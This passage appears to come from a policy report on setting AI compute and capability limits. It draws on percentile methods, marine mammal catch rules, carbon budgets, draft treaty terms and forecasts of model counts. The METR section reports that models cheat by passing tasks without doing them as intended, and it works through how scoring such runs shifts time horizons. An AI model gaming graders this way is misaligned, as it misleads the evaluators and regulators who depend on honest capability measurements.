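| 100% | 3.4 × 10^24 |

A 20 percent chance of a miss lowers the limit to about one eighteenth of what it would be with perfect tests. Even this calculation probably overstates the strength of the test evidence, because the table uses the same chance of a miss, m, for every onset level. A model just past the onset level would have the capability only weakly, so evaluators would be more likely to miss it.

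The finding also has to concern the capability being limited. MIRI's judgment that frontier models aren't yet dangerous is about superintelligence. There isn't a clean record for helping novices with biological weapons, since AI companies say they can't rule out such help. A regulator could reasonably update the distribution for superintelligence and leave the one for biological weapons unchanged.

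A clean record makes a limit of 10^24 FLOP harder to justify by present danger alone. If m, the rate at which tests miss dangerous abilities, is 10 percent, the chance that the onset level is below 10^24 falls from 2.3 percent to about 0.4 percent, and the cost ratio needed to justify the limit rises from 43 to about 270. The case for 10^24 then depends mostly on what future methods could do with the same compute, or on a belief that m is much higher than 10 percent.

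### A percentile rule for marine mammals

US wildlife managers have calculated a limit from a low percentile since the mid-1990s. Fishing gear and ships kill whales, dolphins and seals, and biologists know the size of most populations only roughly. Amendments to the Marine Mammal Protection Act in 1994 require the government to calculate a *Potential Biological Removal*, or PBR, for each population. This is the number of animals that people can remove each year, on top of natural deaths, while the population still reaches or stays at a healthy size. The formula appears in the fisheries service's current instructions, written by Bettridge (2023), in *Guidelines for Preparing Stock Assessment Reports*:

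PBR = N_min × ½R_max × F_r

N_min is a cautious estimate of the number of animals. R_max is the fastest yearly growth rate the population could achieve when small. Managers assume it is 4 percent for whales and dolphins and 12 percent for seals unless they have reliable measurements. F_r is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1, which lowers the limit further for populations in poor or unknown condition.

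The cautious estimate is the 20th percentile of the range from the latest survey:

N_min = N / exp(0.842 × √ln(1 + CV²))

N is the survey's best estimate, and CV, the coefficient of variation, is its standard error as a share of that estimate. For a dolphin population with a best estimate of 10,000 animals, N_min is about 8,460 if the survey is precise (a CV of 0.2) and about 5,530 if it is poor (a CV of 0.8). With the usual recovery factor of 0.5 for a population of unknown status, the PBR is 85 deaths a year in the first case and 55 in the second. A less certain estimate automatically lowers the limit, so anyone who wants a higher limit has a reason to pay for a better survey.

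The fisheries service had originally proposed the 2.5th percentile, which would have cut N_min to about 2,520 with the poor survey. A 1994 workshop chose the 20th instead, according to *U.S. Marine Mammal Stock Assessments* (Barlow, Swartz and colleagues, 1995). The participants wanted at least a 95 percent probability that a population would end up in the healthy range, without restricting fishing more than that goal required. Simulations had shown that the 2.5th percentile, combined with a recovery factor of 0.5, was stricter than necessary.

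To find a better figure, the biologist Paul Wade simulated animal populations. In each run, a simulated survey produced an estimate with random error, the program calculated the PBR from it, and fishing then killed that number of animals on average. Wade repeated every trial 1,000 times and recorded how often the population was in the healthy range after 20 and 100 years. The 20th percentile met the 95 percent goal for both precise and imprecise surveys. The workshop chose a single percentile, though some participants wanted a separate one for each case because one strict enough for every case would be too strict for some.

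The 20th percentile therefore does not mean a 20 percent chance of failure. In the basic simulations, the managers got a new survey every four years, so an estimate that was too high was likely to be corrected the next time, and the population could grow back in between. If a single training run above the onset level caused an irreversible disaster, there would be no chance to correct the limit afterward. An AI ban set at the 20th percentile of the onset level would then have a 20 percent chance of failure, assuming that someone trained a model right at the limit. AI regulators would need to find their own percentile, which they could do with the same procedure of stating the desired outcome and simulating which percentile achieves it.

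The rule uses the percentile to allow for random error in surveys and the recovery factor to allow for systematic error. Wade ran further trials with systematic errors, such as fisheries killing twice as many animals as managers believed, and found that a recovery factor of 0.5 was low enough for populations to still reach the goal. For endangered species, the aim was to delay recovery by no more than 10 percent. The simulations suggested a factor of 0.15, and the workshop chose 0.1 to allow for unforeseen problems.

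Because setting a growth rate too high would do more harm than setting it too low, participants also proposed a stricter statistical test for raising the rate (a significance level of 5 percent) than for lowering it (20 percent). An AI regulator could similarly require stronger evidence to raise a compute limit than to lower it.

A survey loses value as it ages. The workshop agreed to cut the PBR by 20 percent a year once a survey was more than five years old, which would have brought it to zero after ten. Under the current guidelines, biologists instead estimate how far the population may have changed since the survey and take the 20th percentile of the wider range. If they can't do that reliably, the PBR becomes undetermined, which Bettridge notes is not the same as zero. The workshop's rule would have required fisheries to stop killing animals until someone paid for a new survey, whereas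 now a population can go without a figure because nobody has counted it recently. Managers can then use other methods, but *Can we manage marine mammal bycatch effectively in low-data environments?* reports that these give lower and more variable limits than the PBR.

PBR is also a trigger for action, not a ban. NOAA Fisheries' *Frequent Questions* explains that when deaths from commercial fishing exceed PBR, the agency must assemble a team to plan how to reduce those deaths below PBR within six months. Using PBR as a trigger makes occasional errors much easier to tolerate.

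Punt, Siple and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of potential biological removal to monitoring, environmental, and management uncertainties*, tested the rule under harsher conditions. The precision of the surveys made little difference to recovery, which is what the percentile is meant to ensure. Surveys that overstated the population were much more damaging. In the case modelled on the humpback whale, the population had no chance of reaching the healthy range within 100 years when surveys reported twice the true number and the recovery factor was 1. A percentile taken from a biased estimate is still biased. For AI, if a distribution were centred two orders of magnitude too high, choosing a lower percentile would correct the error only by chance.

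The rule also failed when Punt and colleagues added catastrophes that had a 10 percent chance each year of killing half the animals. The probability of recovery fell almost to zero. For whales and dolphins, no limit on fishing deaths could have prevented this, because a population that grows by at most 4 percent a year can't make up for such losses. The test is harsh, but it is useful because the simulations used to choose the 20th percentile left such events out.

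### Fat tails

A bell curve gives very little probability to values far from its centre, and a percentile limit depends on those values. A *fat-tailed* distribution, such as Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, makes extreme values more likely. If this t distribution has the same median and 20th percentile as the running example, nobody could tell the two apart from a few expert judgments about the middle of the range, but their lower percentiles are very different.

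| Percentile | Normal (FLOP) | Fat-tailed (FLOP) | Fat-tailed, with onset below 10^23 ruled out (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | 5.5 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| 5th | 3.4 × 10^24 | 9.2 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 1st | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 3.1 × 10^23 |

The fat tail lowers the 1st percentile more than 200-fold and the 5th almost fourfold, but doesn't affect the 20th. A regulator who wants only a 1 percent chance of error is therefore relying heavily on the shape of the curve, about which there is hardly any evidence.

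The last column shows a partial remedy. If the regulator can rule out an onset level below 10^23 FLOP, the 5th and 1st percentiles return almost exactly to those of the original bell curve. That claim is much easier to support than one about the newest and largest models, because people have used and tested many models above 10^23 FLOP for years. But it holds only for methods people have tried on those models.

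Some people think the lower tail is very fat. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posted its explanation of the thresholds on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought that superintelligence might be possible with 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours of work for a single H100 chip. The chance of an onset level that low is about 1 in 650,000 under the bell curve in the running example and about 1 in 160 under the fat-tailed version. The commenter concluded that nobody could enforce a limit that low in practice, so a plan shouldn't depend on one. If a large part of the probability lies below any level that inspectors can police, lowering the limit further won't remove that part of the risk.

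### When experts disagree about the distribution

The regulator also has to decide whose distribution to use. Suppose one adviser thinks the most likely onset level is 10^25 FLOP and another thinks it is 10^29, each with a standard deviation of 1 in the exponent. If the regulator averages the two exponents to get 27 and keeps the standard deviation of 1, the 5th percentile is 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If it instead adds the two distributions together with a weight of one half each, the 5th percentile is about 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 43 times lower.

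Adding the two advisers' distributions is easier to defend because it preserves the possibility that either adviser is right. The averaged curve makes 10^27 the most likely onset level, although both advisers consider that value improbable.

It also gives the most pessimistic adviser great influence. In this example, almost all the probability below 10^25 comes from one person, and the 5th percentile of the combined distribution is that person's 10th percentile. If one member of an equally weighted panel of ten expects a much lower onset level than the others, the panel's 5th percentile is roughly that member's median. Replacing one panellist could change the limit by several orders of magnitude.

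A regulator could reduce this influence by dropping the most extreme estimates, but a percentile limit is meant to guard against the unlikely case that the pessimist is right. Weighting advisers by the accuracy of their past forecasts would be better in principle, but they have no record of forecasting the onset levels of capabilities that no model has yet shown, even if they have one for benchmark scores or the size of training runs. The regulator can at least choose the panel and the method of combining its answers before anyone gives an estimate, so that nobody can select either one to produce a preferred limit.

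## Limits that depend on other factors and on the date

A percentile limit on compute is valid only for the methods that experts had in mind when they estimated the onset level. If developers find better methods, the same limit carries a larger risk. A *conditional limit* deals with this by stating which other factors must stay fixed. Fixing a second factor can also narrow the range of plausible onset levels for compute, so a regulator may be able to allow more compute at the same risk.

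### The remaining carbon budget

Climate scientists have published conditional limits for years. The *remaining carbon budget* is the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that people can still emit before global warming passes a chosen temperature. The idea works because each tonne adds roughly the same warming whenever someone emits it. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, put this at 0.45°C per thousand billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. Leaving out some smaller corrections, the budget is

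B = (T_max − T_now − T_other) / r

where T_max is the temperature limit, T_now is the warming so far, T_other is the further warming expected from everything except CO2, and r is the warming per tonne.

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) reports that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025, leaving 0.13°C before 1.5°C. If CO2 were the only influence, people could emit about 290 billion tonnes more. Setting aside 0.07°C for other influences lowers the budget to about 130 billion tonnes, the figure Nation Thailand gives for the start of 2026. Each further hundredth of a degree set aside removes 22 billion tonnes, or about six months of emissions at the current rate.

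The other influences include methane, nitrous oxide and aerosols, which are fine particles that cool the planet, mainly by reflecting sunlight. Forster and colleagues attribute part of the recent fast warming to weaker aerosol cooling, so cleaner air reduces the remaining CO2 budget. In 2021 the IPCC gave a budget of 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, but said larger or smaller cuts in other emissions could move the figure by 220 billion tonnes or more in either direction. The budget could therefore be 280 or 720 billion tonnes, depending on emissions it doesn't count.

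The IPCC published budgets for five probabilities, because scientists don't know exactly how much warming each tonne causes and can't decide for governments how much risk to accept. The budget was 900 billion tonnes for a 17 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C and 300 billion for an 83 percent chance. The smaller budget is a percentile limit with a 17 percent chance of failure.

The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, updates the budget every year. Its figure for 1.5°C fell from 170 billion tonnes in 2025, according to Technology Networks' *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025* (2025), to 150 billion tonnes in 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026). At this year's emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes, the 2026 budget would last about three and a half years. dts Nachrichtenagentur's *CO2-Budget für 1,5-Grad-Ziel in vier Jahren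 aufgebraucht* (2025) reported that, for an even chance of staying within each limit, the budget would last four years at the 2025 level of emissions for 1.5°C, 12 years for 1.7°C and 25 years for 2°C.

Emissions explain only part of the decline in the remaining carbon budget since 2020. At about 42 billion tonnes a year, they would have used half of the IPCC's 500 billion tonnes by the end of 2025, leaving about 250 billion, yet recent estimates put the remainder at 130 to 170 billion. Scientists had also revised the inputs to the calculation. Governments can still use the budget because scientists publish the assumptions behind it, so anyone can see which change altered the estimate.

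### Compute limits with the algorithms held fixed

A compute limit has a similar structure. Let E be the effective compute at which a capability appears, measured with today's methods, and let A and P be the gains from later algorithms and later post-training. The onset level in ordinary compute is then

C = E / (A × P)

Because yearly algorithmic progress could be anywhere from threefold to 60-fold, C would have a 400-fold range after two years even if E were known exactly. An effective ban on better algorithms would keep A at 1 and remove that range. The uncertainty in E would remain, just as fixing the path of methane emissions would leave scientists unsure how much warming a tonne of CO2 causes.

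Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and limiting smaller runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on a whitelist kept by the agreement's technical body. Before such a smaller run, the developer would have to provide its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would check the code at the training site, and both would have to approve it in writing.

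The draft also restricts research on methods that would greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs, on ways of training AI outside monitored facilities, and on better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Work on applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal if it didn't advance general capabilities.

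The whitelist makes a secret discovery harder to exploit, because inspectors who found an unknown method in a large run would have evidence of illegal research. But runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. If methods became 100 times as efficient, an unmonitored run could produce what now takes 10^24 FLOP. That gain would take a little over four years if efficiency tripled each year, and just over one year if it rose 60-fold each year.

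The limit on unmonitored hardware would weaken in the same way. The draft lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. After three years of threefold annual progress, less than one H100 could do the work that takes 16 today. Scher and colleagues worry that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute requirements 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of average progress.

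To enforce the research ban, governments could interview researchers, track their employment, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. They expect intelligence agencies to notice large projects, but a small team working on a different approach to AI might need only ordinary hardware. They acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

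### How much compute past innovations needed

If inventing better algorithms required huge experiments, a compute cap would slow algorithmic progress without anyone having to police research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, checked this against past innovations. Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote the draft agreement.

The study lists 36 pre-training innovations that developers used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each one, Barnett took the paper that introduced it, added up the compute for all the models trained in the experiments, and recorded the speed of the hardware. Some papers gave too little information to determine one or both figures.

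The original transformer paper used a single machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 25,000 times less than the proposed threshold for a ban and 250 times less than the proposed threshold for monitoring. FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's main calculations, took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute. Several were quicker ways to get a mathematically identical result, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Such innovations could still need a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, used as much computing capacity as about 50 H100s.

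Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fit under different caps. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, would have ruled out about half of them. So would a hardware cap of eight H100s, which cost roughly $250,000 in 2025. Either cap would have allowed the transformer. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on AI chips are unlikely to do so in rival countries.

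The estimates could be wrong in both directions. The true amount of compute used was higher, because papers usually leave out failed experiments and other researchers often do the compute-intensive work of confirming that an idea holds at larger scale. But researchers under a cap would have run smaller experiments and abandoned weak ideas sooner, so they could probably have made some of the "excluded" discoveries anyway. Barnett also left out post-training and anything that companies kept secret.

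A larger problem is that the count gives every innovation equal weight, when losing half the innovations could mean losing much more or much less than half the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributed most of the measured gain to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and data. Researchers had to train many models of different sizes to find that balance, so a strict cap might have delayed the discovery.

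Research also requires more compute each year. Among innovations that took a measurable amount of compute, that amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels may slow progress, though they would be 10 to 100 times lower than what frontier models used in 2025.

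The draft agreement also uses the figure of 10^24 FLOP, but applies it to each training run, while Barnett's totals include all the experiments in a paper. Researchers could stay under the draft's limit by dividing their work into many runs. To slow research, a regulator would need to cap each organisation's total compute over a period, such as Barnett's example of 10^21 FLOP a month.

### Separate ceilings for post-training and biology

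The draft's ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is meant to hold P steady for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Governments can't withdraw the openly released ones, but they can try to stop large modifications to them.

The ceiling would block some post-training techniques that use a lot of compute. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 20 percent of DeepSeek-R1's compute for post-training. With a total of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, that would be about 8 × 10^23, eight times the ceiling. Techniques that use little compute would still be possible. The preference training for Tülu 405B took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 1/200 of the ceiling and also below the whitelist's threshold. The draft doesn't count prompting as training, because prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A compute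 ceiling therefore only loosely limits how much people gain from post-training, even though it limits how much of it they do.

The draft also sets the ceiling per post-training run, so negotiators would have to specify whether several runs on the same model count together. Otherwise a developer could do two runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP and stay within the limit each time.

Biological models are the main type of AI for which a government has set a separate compute threshold. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as the genomes of viruses. All of a specialised model's training compute goes into one field, so the model may become dangerous in that field at a much smaller scale than a general language model. Compute is also a better guide to the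 relevant capability when it is compared across models trained on the same type of data.

A separate, lower threshold for models trained mostly on biological sequences creates a boundary that developers can exploit. If these sequences made up slightly less than half of a model's training data, its developer could argue that the threshold was 10^26 operations instead of 10^23. A general model trained on scientific papers could also help someone work with a pathogen without the lower threshold applying to it. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), suggests stricter rules for an expert virology system even if it is narrow and can't act by itself, which ties the condition to what the system can do.

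The draft agreement's exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, by contrast, rest on the assumption that a narrow system is less dangerous than a general one trained with the same compute.

### A cap on processing speed

Training compute is also a weaker measure of capability when a model can improve its answers by working on them for longer. Aguirre therefore proposes a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which an AI system runs, along with a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute that goes into it. Both are starting values that governments could adjust.

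The speed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is high. A model with a trillion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 operations to produce a token, so the cap would allow up to 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies writing 50 tokens a second each. It would do little to restrain a single copy, but it would limit how many copies could work together as one system. The lower cap of 10^19 FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* would allow 100,000 copies at the same speed.

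Speed limits can also help enforce a limit on total compute. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring is 16 H100s, which could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone could still break the ban with unmonitored chips, but governments would have two years to find them. Aguirre suggests that manufacturers could build such controls into the hardware, for example by letting each chip connect only to chips on an approved list.

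Faster chips make compute limits harder to enforce over time. A cluster that needs a building today may later fit in a room, and Aguirre notes that the caps could eventually apply to single chips. A limit in FLOP/s stays accurate as chips improve, but inspectors have to find smaller and smaller objects.

### How a limit ages

If a regulator can't stop algorithmic progress, the limit also has to depend on the date. In the running example, the 5th percentile of the onset level is 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how far the limit would have to fall to keep the risk at 5 percent and how much the risk would grow if the regulator left the limit unchanged.

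| Yearly gain from better methods | 5 percent limit after one year (FLOP) | 5 percent limit after two years (FLOP) | Risk of the old limit after one year | Risk of the old limit after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^23 | 9% | 16% |
| 6-fold | 5.7 × 10^23 | 9.4 × 10^22 | 13% | 27% |
| 60-fold | 5.7 × 10^22 | 9.4 × 10^20 | 32% | 77% |

At threefold progress, a two-year-old limit has about three times its original risk. At 60-fold, it is more likely than not to be above the onset level. Replacing it with the correct figure of 9.4 × 10^20 FLOP wouldn't help much, because 16 H100s could do that much training in about 17 hours. However, the 60-fold estimate is for catch-up progress, and a first dangerous model would probably depend on progress at the frontier, which is slower.

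A regulator who doesn't know the rate has to widen the distribution as well as shift it. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the yearly gain is between threefold and 60-fold, and that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The 5 percent limit after two years is then about 9 × 10^21 FLOP. If the regulator knew the gain was 13-fold a year, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, the limit would be 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP.

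If restrictions stopped algorithmic progress, the limit could stay at 3.4 × 10^24, almost 400 times higher than when the rate of progress is unknown. Most of that difference comes from stopping the decline in the limit, and only a factor of about two comes from knowing the rate. Better measurement of algorithmic progress would therefore be a poor substitute for slowing it, at least in this example. Under this calculation, a society that accepted restrictions on research could train much larger models at the same risk.

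The rate of progress also determines how often a limit needs review. To keep the limit within a factor of two of the right value, a regulator would have to revise it every seven or eight months if progress is threefold a year, every four or five months if it is sixfold, and every two months if it is 60-fold. Legislatures rarely work that fast, so a statute could instead include a schedule of falling limits or an expiry date. If neither is possible, the regulator can set the limit at the value it should have at the end of the period, though it will be stricter than necessary until then.

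Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. After five years at that rate, a run of 10^27 FLOP would achieve the performance that takes about 10^29 FLOP today. Aguirre accepts that a compute limit wouldn't be useful for very long if the most capable systems improved this fast.

### The growing number of models

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, but the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it. This conflict mainly affects thresholds that trigger scrutiny, because under a ban nobody may train a model above the threshold.

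In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will pass several thresholds. They projected the total compute available for AI, assuming it grows about fourfold a year, and assigned 30 to 40 percent of it to training models for release. They then divided that compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and simulated this 1,000 times to allow for uncertainty. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 percent interval in brackets.

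| Threshold (FLOP) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

For every threshold that models reach, more models pass it each year than the year before. When Kumar and Manning applied the method to the years 2020 through 2023, all the actual counts fell within the 90 percent intervals. This is a fairly weak test, because they built the statistical model with data from those same years and the intervals are wide.

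The medians are probably too low, since the underlying database includes only notable models, such as widely used or highly cited ones. Kumar and Manning also didn't count versions that other companies modify, some of which the law may cover. On the other hand, the EU wouldn't regulate a model that is available only in China. Other forecasts are even less certain. Erben and colleagues' projections for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP.

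The two reasons for changing a threshold lead to very different numbers. Suppose the EU wanted its threshold at the end of 2028 to correspond to the same capability as 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2025. With threefold progress a year, it would have to lower the threshold to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. To cover the same number of models instead, about 45, it would have to raise the threshold to somewhere around 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The two figures differ by a factor of almost a thousand, and the gap grows every year.

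No single compute threshold can both identify the most advanced models and deal with older capabilities as they spread. Erben and colleagues recommend using a threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models and other means to deal with the older capabilities. The EU can already designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, since a lower one would also capture many old models. A regulator that did lower it could exempt models developed before a certain date, though this would complicate the rules.

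The EU was advised in 2025 to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the existing one would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest this would delay growth in the number of covered models by about two years. They expect 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, close to the 77 they expect above 10^25 by the end of 2026. The higher threshold would also exempt increasingly capable models as methods improve.

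### Thresholds tied to the largest training run

A *frontier-relative threshold* moves with the largest training run, so the number of models it covers stays more stable. For example, a regulator could examine every model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest existing model. Kumar and Manning forecast that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, though the number could be as low as six or as high as 35. The median would be six to eight if the rule covered models within a factor of about three of the largest, and 20 to 24 if it covered models within a factor of about 30.

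A threshold set at a fraction of the largest training run suits a regulator who wants to know what the leading developers are building, but it doesn't track a fixed level of danger. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold at a tenth of that would be 5 × 10^25. If the largest run grew fourfold a year, the threshold would reach 8 × 10^26 in two years. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year, a model just below the new threshold would have 144 times the effective compute of a model just below the original one, and would still escape examination. Kumar and Manning say that the choice of threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

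Erben and colleagues add that developers would find it harder to plan around a moving threshold. It would also give the leading company an incentive to time its announcements, since disclosing a very large run could raise the threshold and free the company's own smaller models from scrutiny. Basing the threshold on the general trend in compute growth instead of the single largest run would make this harder.

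A relative threshold makes little sense for a ban. If everyone obeyed a limit set at a tenth of the largest run, no one would surpass that run and the limit would never move.

### How to revise a limit

Erben and colleagues compare automatic adjustment of this kind with two procedures that rely on human judgment. In regular reviews, officials consult companies and technical experts at fixed intervals, perhaps once or twice a year. This gives them time to study the evidence, but developers may schedule training runs around the reviews, and a breakthrough may come just after one. In ongoing assessment, a permanent expert body can change the threshold whenever the evidence warrants it. This is faster and builds expertise, but it needs more staff and leaves developers less certain about their obligations.

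They tentatively prefer ongoing assessment and structured reviews twice a year. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and what is known about algorithmic efficiency. If evaluations keep showing little risk in the models covered, the regulator should raise the threshold. To reduce surprises, it could publish a projected range for future thresholds, which developers could use to plan training runs that last several months. It could also promise a minimum time between changes, with an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs.

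Compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so the largest runs roughly double between six-monthly reviews. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest allowing for that growth when setting the threshold. A regulator concerned with a fixed level of danger would also look ahead, but would lower the threshold, by a factor of about 1.7 over six months if progress is threefold a year.

Evidence on algorithms would come partly from *ablation studies*, in which researchers remove one technique at a time and measure how much performance falls. Most outsiders can't afford these experiments at frontier scale, so Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators should pay for them. Without that evidence, reviewers could easily count the models above the threshold but would have little basis for judging how capable the models below it had become.

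The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is designed so that compute limits can be tightened quickly. Its director-general could change them immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. The technical body would judge when a change was needed partly by monitoring approved training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to see whether models of a given size were becoming more capable despite the research ban.

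The veto creates a problem if methods keep improving, because the old limit returns whenever the two governments disagree about a lower one. That limit permits more capable models every month. Negotiators could reverse this default by writing a schedule of falling limits into the agreement and requiring both governments' consent to suspend the schedule. A disagreement would then leave the limit too strict instead of too loose, which is the safer error for anyone who thinks a ban is necessary.

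## Limits written on capability instead of compute

A compute limit has to fall as methods improve, and a regulator who only counts operations can't tell how fast. A limit written on capability avoids this problem. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The rule would apply to the same ability in 2030 as in 2026, however little compute such a model needs by then. It would also cover gains from post-training and tools, provided evaluators test the model with both.

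Capability is more closely tied to harm than compute is, and it is easier to test than risk, but a model has to exist before it can be tested. By then someone could steal it, and the developer's own staff may already be using it. Tests on partly trained versions give some warning, but those versions haven't had post-training and will look weaker than the finished model. A capability limit therefore works best as a condition on releasing or using a model. A government that wants to stop anyone from building the model still needs a quantity it can check beforehand.

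Capability limits are also less precise than compute limits. Analysts with good information can estimate training compute to within about a factor of two, while estimates of a single model's capability have differed by more than a factor of 20.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR first establishes how long each task takes a person. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In a simple form, the curve is

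P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours. The time horizon h is the task length at which P is one half, and b determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer.

In June 2026 METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The figure depends on how METR scored runs where the model cheated by passing a task without doing it as intended.

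A hypothetical example shows how much the scoring of cheating can affect a model's time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 40 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30 percent if evaluators count cheating as failure, 50 percent if they exclude those runs, and 70 percent if they count cheating as success. With b equal to 1, the formula turns these rates into time horizons of 17, 40 and 93 hours. If b is 0.5, so that success falls more slowly with task length, the horizons are 7, 40 and 218 hours. A flatter curve makes the point where it crosses 50 percent more sensitive to changes in the success rate.

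If a treaty limited time horizons to 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well within the limit on METR's lowest reading, and its horizon could grow 3.5-fold before reaching it. On the middle reading it would be at nearly twice the limit, and on the highest at almost seven times. Whether the model was legal would depend only on the scoring rule. If time horizons double every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest readings equals about a year and a half of progress.

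METR had already warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only the lowest figure is short enough for those tasks to measure reliably, and a limit of 40 hours is too long.

It isn't obvious how a regulator should score a run in which the model cheats, because evaluators don't learn whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure assumes that it couldn't, and gives a lower score to a model that cheats more, so a developer could stay under the limit by leaving the cheating uncorrected. Counting the run as a success is more cautious, but may restrict a model that is only good at fooling the grader. If evaluators have noticed the loophole and have time, the best option is to close it and run the test again. A treaty would at least have to set the tasks and the scoring rule before anyone tested a model against its limit.

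### Treating a threshold as reached

AI companies often can't tell from test results whether a model has passed one of their capability thresholds. Several have adopted a rule of treating a threshold as reached unless they can rule that out.

Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company hadn't established that the model could give dangerous help, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. OpenAI did something similar on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to its system card, OpenAI treated the model as having "High" cyber capability as a precaution, the first time it had done so for a launch.

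In the third case, OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model and said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening its controls, people inside the company would have worked with the model under weaker ones for more than three weeks.

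The rule reduces misses but adds false alarms. Suppose 100 models are tested and ten have a dangerous capability. The tests prove the capability in three, clear 60 (one of them wrongly) and leave 37 unresolved. A company that acts only on proof misses seven dangerous models. If it also applies safeguards to the unresolved models, it misses only one but restricts 31 harmless ones. That is about five false alarms for each miss avoided, so the rule is worthwhile if a miss does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm.

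The rule for setting percentile limits also gives the probability above which a single model should have safeguards. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are worth applying once the chance that the model has the capability exceeds 5 percent. The phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability, so one company could invoke it at 1 percent and another only at 30 percent.

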